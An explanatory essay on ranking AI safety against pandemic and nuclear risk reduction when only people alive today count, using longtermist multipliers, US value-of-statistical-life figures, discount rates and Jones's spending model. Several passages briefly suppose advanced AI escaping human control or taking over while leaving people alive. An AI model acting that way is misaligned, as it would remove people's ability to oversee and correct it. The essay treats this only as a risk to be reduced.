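# AI safety versus pandemic and nuclear risk reduction when only people alive today count

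## What changes when only people alive today count?

Global catastrophic risks are dangers that could kill a large part of humanity within a few years. Most writing on them focuses on nuclear war, pandemics (especially those people might start with engineered pathogens) and advanced AI systems that escape human control. Each has its own field of prevention. Nuclear risk reduction includes arms control, diplomacy and safer command systems. Biosecurity, or pandemic prevention, is work to prevent or contain natural, accidental or deliberate outbreaks. AI safety is technical and policy work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. Governments and donors cannot fund everything, so they have to rank these fields, at least roughly.

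Many of the people who rank AI safety first are longtermists, who believe that protecting future generations should be a key moral priority. They usually argue from the risk of extinction, meaning the death of all or nearly all humans, or from the broader risk of existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe permanently destroys humanity's long-term potential, whether or not it kills everyone. By these measures, AI tends to rank well above pandemics and nuclear war. *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, by Shulman and Thornley, starts from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the chance of existential catastrophe over a century: 10% from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 0.1% from nuclear war. It is much less obvious whether AI still ranks first when future generations are not counted.

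### The case from future generations

The best-known version of the longtermist argument comes from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. Parfit believed that the difference between the two wars was far bigger than the difference between peace and the first war, though he thought most people see it the other way around. The Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilization is only a few thousand years old, so the survivors of the 99% war might still have almost all of human history ahead of them. He expected agreement both from utilitarians, who care about the total sum of happiness, and from people who care more about science, art and moral progress, where the highest achievements would presumably come in later centuries.

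He was partly right about what most people think. The British Psychological Society reported that Stefan Schubert and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,251 members of the British public versions of the comparison that used 80% instead of 99%. Only 23% judged extinction to be uniquely bad. According to Shulman and Thornley, that share rose to 50% when the researchers prompted people to think about long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked them to suppose that future life would be much better than life today.

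Parfit's judgement can be included in a calculation as a *longtermist multiplier*, the factor by which extinction counts as worse than the deaths it causes because it also prevents future generations from existing. With a multiplier of 1, extinction is as bad as 8.2 billion deaths. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, two philosophers who defend longtermism, estimate that 10²⁴ people can be expected to live in the future, a figure that *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (Alexandrie and Eden, 2023) reuses. Dividing that figure by the roughly 8 billion people alive today gives a multiplier of about 125 trillion. At that rate, cutting the chance of extinction by one part in a trillion is worth a trillion lives, more than a hundred times the number of people alive today.

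This is why Shulman and Thornley object that the longtermist argument "overshoots". A government that fully acted on it would go beyond a sensible biosecurity budget to raise taxes on consumption, cut Social Security and many kinds of medical care, and perhaps build sealed underground colonies whose residents train to restart civilization. Voters would not tolerate this for long, and many of them already reject the argument's premise.

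### Who leaves future generations out

The alternative is the *present-generation view*, which counts only a decision's effects on people alive today. Hardly anyone who argues from it thinks it is the whole of morality. Shulman and Thornley use it because it is the weaker premise. American agencies already weigh the cost of a regulation against the deaths it is expected to prevent, valuing each death at a fixed sum. If catastrophe prevention passes that test on the interests of living Americans alone, the case for it does not depend on the interests of people not yet born. Bostrom (2026) takes a similar approach in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counting only existing people to work out how fast to develop AI far beyond human ability. He treats this approach as one component of a more plausible ethics and does not endorse it outright.

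Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, had a more practical reason. He wanted a better pitch for newcomers to effective altruism, the movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. He thinks anyone who accepts that AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction within Nanda's lifetime, or that biological risks have at least a 0.1% chance, has sufficient reason to work on that problem. In his view, the philosophy of future generations only gives listeners another claim to reject. Nanda also doubts much of that philosophy. He gives people now alive somewhat more weight than the next generations and much more than distant ones, and says this has made no important difference to what he does.

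Alexander (2022), in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, made the same case more bluntly, saying the danger is that AI might kill "you and everyone you know". He also constructed a case where longtermists and people who ignore the future would rank the options differently. Suppose a donor can either lift a billion people out of poverty for certain or fund a 1% chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill all 10 billion people on Earth. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option prevents the equivalent of 100 million deaths in expectation. Someone who ignores the future is indifferent, while a longtermist strongly prefers to prevent the war. But Alexander admitted that he had to make the poverty relief certain to get this result, and he doubted that real choices look like this.

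Nanda's argument relies on the probability of disaster, which doesn't show how much a dollar or a career would change it. *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* (Lifland, 2022) raises this objection and gives some rough estimates. When future people are left out, it finds that work on existential risks, work on nuclear war and ordinary global health charity all cost about the same per life saved, though only to within a factor of 10 to 100 because the inputs are so uncertain. One commenter on the essay thought that making existential risk the top priority probably requires valuing future generations at 10 to 100 times the present one, a multiplier far below 125 trillion but still above 1.

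In his reply to Alexander, MacAskill did not deny that people who give weight to future generations and people who don't might currently favour the same projects. He thought this agreement was liable to end as more money arrived or the evidence changed.

### The arithmetic

On the present-generation view, the quantity to compare across fields is this:

**expected present deaths prevented per dollar = (probability of the disaster × share of people killed × population × share of the risk removed) ÷ cost**

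"Expected" here has its statistical sense, so a 1% chance of 100 deaths counts as one expected death. The first three factors measure the size of the risk. *Tractability* is the share of the risk that a given amount of money removes.

Suppose a world of 8.2 billion people faces two hypothetical risks. Risk A has a 1% chance of killing everyone, and Risk B has a 10% chance of killing 15% of the population. Risk B is a risk of sub-extinction catastrophe, meaning one that causes mass deaths but leaves survivors.

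| | Chance | Share killed | Expected present deaths | With a multiplier of 100 on extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 1% | 100% | 82 million | 8.2 billion |
| Risk B | 10% | 15% | 123 million | 123 million |

Counting only deaths, B is 1.5 times as bad as A. With the multiplier, A is about 67 times as bad as B. Any multiplier above 1.5 would make A worse than B.

Dropping the multiplier doesn't necessarily lower AI safety's rank, even though AI is the risk that people most associate with extinction, because it shrinks the value of preventing extinction from *any* cause by the same factor. For example, if two risks kill either everybody or nobody, one with a 3% chance and the other with a 1% chance, the first is three times as bad with or without a multiplier of 100. The ranking can change only if the risks also differ in how many deaths they cause short of extinction, when they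 arrive, or how tractable they are.

Deaths short of extinction matter most for nuclear war. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at about 5%, fifty times his estimate for a nuclear war that amounts to an existential catastrophe. A longtermist cares mainly about the existential risk, but the expected deaths of people alive today depend mainly on the chance of full-scale war. Shulman and Thornley therefore expect nuclear work to rank higher under a government's cost-benefit analysis than under a longtermist policy. Refuges rank lower when only people alive today count, because a well-stocked bunker would save almost none of them. A longtermist values such a bunker highly because it might let a few thousand people rebuild civilization.

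Some existential catastrophes kill no one. MacAskill worries that people might control AI and use it to lock in bad values permanently, and he thinks this could lose a large part of the future's expected value. Such an outcome counts as zero deaths in the formula. An estimate of *existential* risk from AI therefore cannot be used in the formula as the probability that everyone dies.

The timing of extinction barely matters under a large multiplier, because nearly all the lives at stake lie beyond 2100 whether it comes next year or in seventy years. If only people alive today count, a later disaster matters less, because fewer of them will still be alive and those who are will have less life left to lose. A commenter on Lifland's essay raised this objection to its figures, which multiply risks spread over a century by the full present population. If Risk A could strike only after 40% of the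 people now alive had died of other causes, the expected deaths among them from Risk A would fall from 82 million to 49 million.

Tractability matters with or without a multiplier, but it is far more likely to decide the ranking when the gap between risks is small. With the multiplier, A is 67 times as bad as B, so a dollar spent on B has to remove 67 times as large a share of the risk to compete. Without it, if a billion dollars removes 1% of Risk A, it prevents 820,000 expected deaths, and a billion spent on B matches that by removing two-thirds of 1%. Even people who think AI is far more likely to cause a catastrophe can find the practical comparison close. In *Ajeya's Quick takes*, Ajeya Cotra (2025) estimated existential risk at roughly 20–30% from AI and 1–3% from biological threats, but still suggested that a number of generalists should probably move from AI to biosecurity, where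 the work was more neglected and more straightforward.

### Is extinction special even in the long run?

So far the multiplier has applied to Risk A but not to Risk B. The economists Alexandrie and Eden question that difference on longtermist grounds. They accept that value rises in proportion to the number of good lives, whenever people live them, and that most of those lives lie in the far future. But they dispute an assumption they call "recovery", that after any disaster short of extinction, the population eventually returns to the level it would have reached without the disaster.

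Their measure is the *long-term value ratio*, the percentage of all present and future lives lost to a disaster divided by the percentage of present lives lost. Extinction scores 1 because both percentages are 100%. A disaster that kills half of humanity scores close to 0 if the population soon recovers and a long future follows. If the population instead remains forever at half the size it would otherwise have been, the disaster scores 1, the same as extinction.

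The ratio measures cost-effectiveness only under certain assumptions about policymakers. Alexandrie and Eden assume that policymakers care only about current lives and have already allocated their money so that an extra dollar does equal good against every risk. This means C′ᵢ × (Uᵢ − U₀) = λ for each risk *i*, where C′ᵢ is the change in the risk's probability per extra dollar, Uᵢ − U₀ is the loss of current lives if it happens, and λ is the same for all risks. A small longtermist donor faces the same C′ᵢ but cares about Wᵢ − W₀, the loss of current *and* future lives. The donor's extra dollar is therefore worth λ × (Wᵢ − W₀)/(Uᵢ − U₀). Differences in tractability cancel out, so the donor can compare risks by the ratio alone.

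Whether recovery happens depends on how many children the survivors have. If half the population vanished and the farms and factories stayed, each survivor would have twice as much capital to work with, and wages would rise, much as living standards seem to have risen in Europe after the Black Death. Alexandrie and Eden work through three models of what happens next:

- If social norms fix family size, higher wages change nothing. The population stays 50% below its old path, and the ratio is 1 for a disaster of any size.
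- In the Malthusian model, where natural resources cap the population, richer survivors have more children until the gap closes. Recovery holds here.
- In the Barro-Becker model, the standard economic model of modern fertility, higher wages let parents afford more children but also make time away from work more expensive. In Alexandrie and Eden's calibration, a disaster that kills less than about 13% of people leaves a proportionally smaller loss in the long run, while a bigger one leaves a proportionally larger loss. The ratio peaks for disasters that kill about 35%.

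They treat the calibration only as evidence that ratios above 1 are possible. Their more robust result concerns disasters that destroy people and capital together. A nuclear war that killed half the population and destroyed half the capital stock would leave wages and wealth per head unchanged. In economic models of fertility, survivors would then have no reason to change their family size, so the loss would be permanent. A pandemic leaves capital intact, so its long-run effect could be proportionally larger or smaller than its death toll.

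In the invented example, if B's 15% loss lasts forever, the multiplier of 100 applies to B as well. B's figure then rises from 123 million to 12.3 billion, compared with 8.2 billion for A, so B ranks first again. A longtermist who doesn't expect recovery can therefore reach the same ranking as someone who ignores future generations.

This depends on several assumptions. Production must have constant returns to scale, meaning that half the workers with half the capital produce half the output. Population size must not affect the pace of invention, a possibility Alexandrie and Eden set aside. The fertility model must also stay true for as long as humanity lasts. They assume it does in a deliberately rough calculation, which finds that $100 spent on malaria nets and matching capital investment adds about a thousand times as many future lives as Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for biosecurity,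 but they warn readers not to take the result literally. Malthusian conditions might also return, either because evolution favours people who want large families or because limits on land or energy constrain AI-driven growth. The population would then recover after all, though with fertility now below replacement in many high- and middle-income countries, it could just as easily decline.

The assumption about policymakers looks weaker still, since few who study these risks believe that governments have equalised what a dollar buys against AI, pandemics and nuclear war. Shulman and Thornley put American biosecurity spending at about $3 billion in 2019 and world spending on catastrophic AI risk at under $100 million a year. They blame widespread ignorance of the risks and politicians' lack of incentive to act. If the last dollar saves more living people in one field than in another, tractability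 no longer cancels out of the comparison, and the long-term value ratio is not enough to rank the fields.

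## How do governments decide what preventing a catastrophe is worth?

Ranking AI safety, biosecurity and nuclear work by cost-effectiveness requires a way to weigh money against deaths. American agencies have had one since the 1980s, when presidents began to require cost-benefit analysis of major regulations. Because agencies value each death prevented at a fixed sum, they can use the same method to assess fixing a dangerous road junction or preventing a nuclear war. Shulman and Thornley use it to argue that the United States should spend hundreds of billions of dollars on preventing catastrophes. But they apply it to a combined package, and AI safety makes up only about 3% of the cost they itemise.

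### The value of a statistical life

Economists call the fixed sum the *value of a statistical life* (VSL). *Mortality Risk Valuation*, an explainer from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), gives a simple example. Suppose 100,000 people would pay an average of $100 each to cut their own risk of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the VSL is $10 million. The VSL is not the amount anyone would pay to escape certain death. EPA has proposed replacing the term with "value of mortality risk reduction" because people keep mistaking it for the price of a person.

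Economists can ask people what they would pay to reduce their risk of death, or infer it from behaviour, such as purchases of smoke alarms and the extra wages for dangerous jobs. Suppose workers want an extra $1,400 a year to accept a job with a 1 in 10,000 higher yearly risk of death. Their choice implies a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $14 million. American agencies rely mainly on wage studies, while European agencies tend to use surveys.

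A policy passes the cost-benefit test if its total benefits exceed its total costs, even if it leaves some people worse off. Passing doesn't oblige anyone to adopt the policy, and some environmental laws prohibit agencies from using the test.

The main federal guidance on regulatory analysis, Circular A-4 from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), lets each agency choose its own value of a statistical life (VSL). According to the Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations*, agencies should not vary the VSL by age, though OMB encourages them to consider a second estimate based on years of life saved. A death at 20 counts the same as a death at 80 under the VSL, but much more under the second estimate.

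### The figures in force in late 2026

The US Department of Transportation currently values each death prevented at $14.2 million. This figure took effect in March 2026 under the department's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which provides for regular adjustments for inflation and real incomes. Shulman and Thornley use the department's figure for 2021, which was $11.8 million.

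The health department's figure is almost the same. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives a central estimate of $14.1 million per death prevented in 2026, with low and high estimates of $6.6 million and $21.5 million. To value a life-year, the department divides the VSL by the discounted life expectancy of a 40-year-old. A 40-year-old can expect to live 40.7 more years, or 23.1 when discounted at 3% a year, so each life-year is worth about $611,000.

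EPA's default value of a statistical life (VSL) remains $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, which its analysts have to update to the year of their analysis. But an agency can decline to use a VSL. In January 2026, EPA announced that it would stop putting a money value on certain health effects of ozone and fine particles. It blamed the uncertainty of the estimates, according to The Regulatory Review's *Valuing and Devaluing Regulatory Benefits* (2026). Estimates of what AI safety work achieves are far more uncertain than estimates of what air pollution does, so an agency that applied this standard consistently would presumably not put a money value on AI safety work's effects either.

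The other official input is the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which later costs and benefits count for less. At 7%, a death prevented ten years from now counts for about half as much as one prevented today, and at 3%, about three-quarters as much. The 2003 version of Circular A-4 requires agencies to report results at both rates. The Biden administration replaced them with a single rate of 2% in November 2023. EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* recounts that President Trump ordered OMB to bring back the 2003 version. OMB rescinded the newer version in February 2025, and its *Accounting Methods under EO 14192* confirms that regulators must again use both 3% and 7%.

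Most catastrophe prevention would be federal spending, though, which comes under a different document, Circular A-94. OMB's *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025) restored the 1992 version, which has a default discount rate of 7%. OMB also publishes much lower rates based on Treasury borrowing, currently 1.1% to 2.0% after inflation, but OMB (2026) does not allow their use in regulatory analysis or in benefit-cost analysis of public investment. A government analyst assessing a catastrophe-prevention package today would therefore have to start from 7%, the least favourable of these rates.

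### From a 17% risk to $646 billion

Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They use Ord's estimates for the next century of a 10% existential risk from AI, a 3% existential risk from engineered pandemics, and a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war. If the risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%, which leaves about a 17% chance of at least one. Spread evenly over the century, that comes to about 1.85% per decade.

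The world population should stay below 9 billion until 2035, so a disaster that kills at least 5 billion would kill at least five people in nine. If Americans face the same danger as everyone else, each has a 5/9 × 1.85% chance of dying in such a disaster over the decade, or about 1.03%. Some Americans will die of other causes first, which brings the average down to about 1%. Shulman and Thornley estimate that this is roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

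The 17% may be too high. Ord's 10% for AI covers any existential catastrophe, which could include a takeover that left most people alive. The 5% for nuclear war belongs in the total only if a full-scale war would kill 5 billion people, mostly through famine after smoke from burning cities blocked the sun. One estimate they cite puts expected famine deaths after a US-Russian war at 5.5 billion, but Shulman expects fewer, though still billions. Without the 5% for nuclear war, the combined risk is 1 − 0.90 × 0.97, or 12.7% over the century, and an American's risk over the decade falls to about 0.75%. On the other hand, the 3% for pandemics leaves out any that would kill 5 billion people without permanently destroying humanity's potential.

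The money calculation starts from how much the package would reduce the risk. It doesn't use the 17%, which only helps readers judge whether that reduction is plausible.

The package would run for ten years. For pandemics, it includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines for the virus families most likely to cause outbreaks, safer laboratories, and a network that monitors wastewater for unfamiliar pathogens. For nuclear war, it includes taking American missiles off hair-trigger alert, keeping AI out of nuclear command systems, and strengthening international inspections. For AI, it would fund research on how to make very powerful systems do what people intend, how those systems work internally, and what rules and institutions should govern them.

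Shulman and Thornley expect this package to cost less than $400 billion and to cut the risk of a global catastrophe over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points (pp). The 0.1pp figure is their judgement rather than the output of a model. They ask readers to imagine an enormous set of worlds like this one, which differ only in the things we are uncertain about, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one world in 1,000. A 0.1pp reduction would remove about a twentieth of the 1.85% risk, which doesn't seem like much to expect from $400 billion.

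The rest is arithmetic:

1. A cut of 0.1pp in the risk of catastrophe, multiplied by 5/9, takes at least 0.055pp off each American's risk of death.
2. Across 330 million Americans, 0.055pp comes to 181,500 expected deaths prevented.
3. At $7 million each, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, preventing those deaths is worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the government pays everything at the start and the benefit arrives only after ten years, discounting at 7% gives $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ = $646 billion.
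5. About 80% of the American life-years saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2035 would go to Americans who were already alive in 2025, and 80% of $646 billion is about $517 billion.

Only the last step fits the present-generation view. The package still passes the cost-benefit test there, with benefits about 1.3 times its cost. The argument also doesn't stretch the VSL far beyond its normal use. A risk reduction of 0.055 percentage points is about 1 in 1,800 over a decade, and EPA regulations typically reduce people's risk by up to 1 in 1,000 *per year*.

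The package looks better under the official figures now in force. The table below repeats steps 2 to 4 with those figures, keeping the cut at 0.1 percentage points and the cost at $400 billion, not adjusted for inflation.

| VSL | Discount rate | Value of a 0.1pp cut | Benefit-cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| $7 million (their conservative case) | 7% | $646 billion | 1.6 |
| $6.6 million (health department, low, 2026) | 7% | $609 billion | 1.5 |
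| $14.2 million (Transportation, current) | 7% | $1.31 trillion | 3.3 |
| $14.2 million (Transportation, current) | 3% | $1.92 trillion | 4.8 |

Shulman and Thornley prefer a VSL of $11.8 million, a discount rate of 3% and a 0.5pp cut in risk. These inputs give a benefit of about $8.05 trillion and a benefit-cost ratio above 20, about 12 times the ratio in the conservative case. The higher VSL raises the ratio by a factor of 1.7, the lower discount rate by 1.5 and the larger cut by 5. A 0.5pp cut would remove 27% of all the risk they estimate for the decade, rather than about 5%. They give no separate argument for this much stronger claim.

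The result also depends on the value placed on a year of life. American researchers often judge medical treatments against a threshold of $50,000 per quality-adjusted life-year, or year in full health. Shulman and Thornley object that this number has no particular justification and has not risen with inflation or incomes since the mid-1990s. They calculate that the 0.1-percentage-point cut would be worth about $412 billion at $100,000 per year, which barely covers the cost. At $50,000 it would be worth about $206 billion, so the package as a whole would be worth less than it costs. The health department uses a far higher value for regulation, $726,000 per quality-adjusted life-year at a 3% discount rate.

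All of these totals leave out foreigners, who make up about 96% of the people at risk. Cutting the chance of a disaster that kills 5 billion people by 0.1pp prevents 5 million expected deaths worldwide, at $80,000 each if the package costs $400 billion. That is much less than the Department of Transportation is willing to spend to prevent a death, though donors can save lives in poor countries for far less still. Shulman and Thornley see the foreign benefits as a reason for other countries to share the cost. A $1 trillion project that reduced the risk by the same amount would cost the United States more than a conservative estimate of the benefit to Americans, but a coalition of countries could still find it worthwhile.

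### How much each part has to achieve

Shulman and Thornley break down the cost in a footnote. President Biden's 2023 budget requested $88.2 billion for pandemic preparedness over five years, which they double to cover a decade. The wastewater network would cost $18.4 billion to set up and $10.4 billion a year to run. A larger budget for the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, would cost $80 million a year. Over the decade, these biosecurity items add up to $299.6 billion. Nuclear work and AI safety get up to $10 billion each, which brings the total to at most $319.6 billion. They give this as "less than $400 billion".

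Shulman and Thornley don't say how much of the 0.1pp comes from each field, so their result for the package can't be used to rank the fields. Suppose biosecurity delivers 0.098pp, and AI safety and nuclear work deliver 0.001pp each. Biosecurity's benefits are then about twice its cost, while the other two cost more than their benefits are worth. Now suppose biosecurity and AI safety deliver 0.04pp each and nuclear work delivers 0.02pp. AI safety then returns about 26 times its cost and nuclear work about 13 times, while biosecurity costs more than its benefits are worth. Both splits are hypothetical, but each adds up to 0.1pp, so the result for the package would be the same.

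Their inputs do allow a break-even calculation for each field. If a cut of 0.1pp is worth $646 billion, the cut that just repays a given cost is:

**break-even cut = cost ÷ $646 billion × 0.1pp**

The last column of the table compares each result with the risk to be reduced. Ord's estimates for the century, spread evenly over ten decades, come to about 1.05% per decade for AI, 0.30% for engineered pandemics and 0.51% for full-scale nuclear war.

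| Field | Cost over the decade | Break-even cut | Share of that risk it must remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | $299.6 billion | 0.046pp | 15% |
| AI safety | up to $10 billion | 0.0015pp | 0.15% |
| Nuclear work | up to $10 billion | 0.0015pp | 0.3% |

Counting only Americans alive in 2025 raises every break-even cut in risk by a quarter, to 0.058 percentage points for biosecurity and 0.0019 each for AI safety and nuclear risk reduction. Biosecurity still has to cut the risk of a global catastrophe by about 30 times as many percentage points as AI safety does, because it costs 30 times as much. Ord considers engineered pandemics less likely than an AI catastrophe, so biosecurity has to remove about 100 times as large a share of its own risk as AI safety does.

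This is fair evidence that AI safety work doesn't have to achieve much to be worth $10 billion, but it doesn't show how much the work will achieve, so the case for putting AI safety first is weaker than it looks. A research programme can easily spend $10 billion and remove none of the risk, whereas a stockpile of protective equipment will at least exist when an outbreak starts. The cost estimates also differ in kind. Most of the biosecurity figure comes from a budget request and a costed design for a monitoring network, while the AI figure is only a rough upper limit on what the work might cost.

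Biosecurity also combines measures with very different break-even points. The extra money for the Biological Weapons Convention, $0.8 billion over the decade, would break even with a cut in risk of 0.00012 percentage points, less than a tenth of what AI safety needs. Leaving out the wastewater network, which accounts for $122.4 billion, lowers the break-even cut for the rest of biosecurity from 0.046 to 0.027 percentage points. A government with $10 billion to spare would compare AI safety with the best $10 billion of biosecurity spending rather than with the average over $300 billion.

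More importantly, the calculation only counts disasters that kill at least 5 billion people. If the monitoring network stops a pandemic that would have killed 50 million, the table shows no benefit. The same is true if diplomacy prevents a nuclear war that would have killed 500 million, or if AI safety work prevents an accident that would have killed a million. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that this understates the benefits, especially for pandemics, and argue separately that their biosecurity measures would pay for themselves against Covid-scale outbreaks. Including smaller disasters would raise the value of all three fields, probably by very different amounts.

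The threshold also doesn't distinguish between death tolls above 5 billion, so the calculation gives every American a 5/9 chance of dying in any of the three disasters. If an AI catastrophe would kill everyone, the chance is 9/9, and the break-even cut for AI safety falls from 0.0015pp to about 0.0009pp. If people survive under the control of machines in half of Ord's 10%, the risk of death from AI that safety work could remove is only half as large. The ranking of the three fields therefore depends on information that the package calculation leaves out.

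### What voters would accept

Shulman and Thornley's second reason for preferring cost-benefit analysis is that democratic governments could use it. A government that fully acted on the longtermist argument would raise taxes and cut benefits in ways voters would reject. It would also have reason to pay researchers large salaries to stay away from technologies that carry even a very small existential risk, and it would regulate new technology so cautiously that people alive today might miss out on cures for diseases. Cost-benefit analysis largely avoids this problem because it starts from what citizens are willing to pay, so it rarely requires much more of them than is in their own interest.

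They also argue that longtermists would lose little by settling for this, because the most promising ways to reduce existential risk, including AI safety, already pass the ordinary test, and further measures would reduce the risk by less and less. For example, they imagine a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people this decade, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, for a combined risk of 1%. Safer research would halve the first probability and a monitoring network would halve the second, so either alone would cut the combined risk by 0.5 percentage points. But if the network already exists, safer research would cut it by only another 0.25 points.

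The example shows why returns diminish when two measures act on the same chain of events. It is less helpful for AI because it is hard to tell whether the first $10 billion would remove most of the risk that money can remove or hardly any of it. If it removes hardly any, a longtermist government might keep spending long after a government guided by cost-benefit analysis had stopped, and the two policies would no longer leave similar levels of risk.

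### Refuges and the price of a moral commitment

The two policies differ most clearly on refuges. Shulman and Thornley call refuges *pure longtermist goods*, which do little for people alive today but improve humanity's long-term prospects. The ordinary test would usually justify spending almost nothing on them. One exception is an island country that prepares to feed itself and seal its borders, because this refuge protects everyone who already lives there.

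Their solution is to count what living people would pay for the sake of others, which they call *altruistic willingness to pay*. The legal scholars Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein had already argued that cost-benefit analysis should include people's moral commitments, and there are precedents. When the Department of Justice assessed a rule on access for disabled people, it considered what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. A court struck down the Interior Department's method for measuring environmental damage because it ignored the value people place on wilderness they may never visit.

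One objection is that people who care about others should also care about what those others have to pay, so the two concerns cancel out. Shulman and Thornley accept this for ordinary policies but point out that future generations won't be paying for today's refuges. If Americans were willing to contribute an average of $5 a year to pure longtermist goods, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year on them, which Shulman and Thornley think is enough for extensive refuges.

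This brings future generations back into the calculation, but only as far as living people care about them. In effect, voters set the longtermist multiplier by how much they are willing to pay. At $5 each, the total would be $1.65 billion, about 4% of the $40 billion a year that the main package might cost, so the multiplier would be small.

### Ord's objection

Ord, whose estimates supply the 17%, disputes the claim that longtermism demands too much. Many moral traditions treat the end of humanity as especially bad without demanding unlimited sacrifice to prevent it. Someone might feel that each generation belongs to a partnership with those before and after it and must not be the one to end it. People who believe that everyone matters equally, whenever they live, can also accept limits on what a government may force people to give up. Most people already believe that everyone matters equally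 regardless of race or birthplace, without concluding that governments may impose unlimited burdens on their citizens to help foreigners.

He also said his own proposals were modest. He estimated that the world spends less than a thousandth of a percent of its income on preventing existential catastrophes, and suggested increasing this at least a hundredfold, perhaps aiming for 1% in the longer run. He thought this was close to what Shulman and Thornley wanted, since their $400 billion is about 2% of annual US GDP.

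They replied that their objection about overshooting was aimed at the best-known longtermist argument, which starts from the enormous number of people who might live in the future. They agreed that other longtermist arguments don't overshoot, but complained that governments can't use these to decide when to stop. An official still needs to know how much risk a project has to remove per billion dollars to be worth funding. They also corrected the comparison of budgets. Their $400 billion covers ten years, so it comes to about 0.2% of GDP a year, a fifth of the share that Ord suggested as a long-term goal for the world.

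Ord's examples show that caring about the far future need not lead to extreme policies. But Shulman and Thornley are right that an official can set a budget using the value of a statistical life and a discount rate, not a sense of partnership between generations. The result still depends heavily on the discount rate. At the 2% rate that the Biden administration chose for regulatory analysis, their conservative estimate of the benefit would be $1.04 trillion instead of $646 billion, about 60% more for the same reduction in risk.

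## How much would a society that ignores future generations spend, and on which risks?

Shulman and Thornley check whether the benefits of a package of measures exceed its cost, while the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how big the budget should be. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), he concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year to make AI safer is justified under most of his assumptions, even if future generations count for nothing. His published chapter reaches the same conclusion, and he cited the 2025 results in a May 2026 talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*.

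Jones's method is useful for comparing AI with other hazards. But his figures appear to contain a mistake in the units of time, which makes the recommended budgets much too large for the risks he assumes.

### A choice between consumption and safety

Jones took the idea from Covid. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a death rate of about 0.3%. He doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount. But many experts think AI is at least as dangerous as Covid, so he thought a similar sacrifice might be worthwhile.

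He begins with a quick calculation. If preventing one death is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person. American GDP is about $85,000 per person, so people would give up more than a year's income to eliminate the risk. Spread over two decades, that is at least 5% of GDP a year. But this is the most they would pay to eliminate the entire risk, and nobody knows how to do that.

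The full model therefore includes the effect of spending. A representative person divides income *y* between consumption *c* and safety spending *x*. At the end of a period, which lasts ten years in the baseline case, AI causes extinction with probability δ(x). If it doesn't, the danger has passed. The person chooses *x* to maximise:

**u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV, where c + x = y**

Here u(c) is welfare from consumption during the period, V is welfare over the rest of life for someone who survives, and β discounts V because it comes later. At the best budget, the last dollar spent on safety adds exactly as much expected welfare as the last dollar of consumption, or u′(c) = −δ′(x)βV. Jones rearranges this condition into a product of three factors:

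**s ÷ (1 − s) = responsiveness of the risk × size of the risk × value of life**

The share of income a person should spend on safety, *s*, depends on three quantities. Responsiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The size of the risk is the probability of extinction that remains when the share spent is *s*. The value of life is what the rest of a person's life is worth, in years of current consumption. Americans consume about $56,000 a year each, so a life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption. With a responsiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the product of the three is 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, and the person should spend a little under 1.8% of income on safety.

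Responsiveness and the remaining risk both change as the budget grows, so Jones needs a formula for how risk responds to money:

**δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)**

The risk without any spending is δ₀. Spending can remove at most a share φ of that risk, with diminishing returns, and α determines how quickly the removable part falls as spending rises. Jones chooses α by guessing how much of the removable risk would disappear if the country spent a year's GDP on reducing it.

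| Input | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk without spending | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of the risk that money can remove | 50% | 0–100% |
| Share of the removable risk that a year's GDP removes | 50% | 0–99% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5–15 million |
| Years until the risk arrives | 10 | 5–20 |

In the baseline case, spending a full year's GDP cuts the risk from 1% to 0.75%. Jones also discounts the future at 1% a year and assumes that halving someone's consumption makes an extra dollar four times as valuable to them.

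### What the model recommends

With the baseline inputs, the best budget is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which reduces the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones then changes one input at a time.

| Change from the baseline | Best budget, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| Extinction risk of 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Extinction risk of 2% | 23.2 |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 |
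| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 |
| Life worth $5 million | 8.3 |
| Risk arrives in 20 years | 10.2 |
| One future generation counts | 29.5 |

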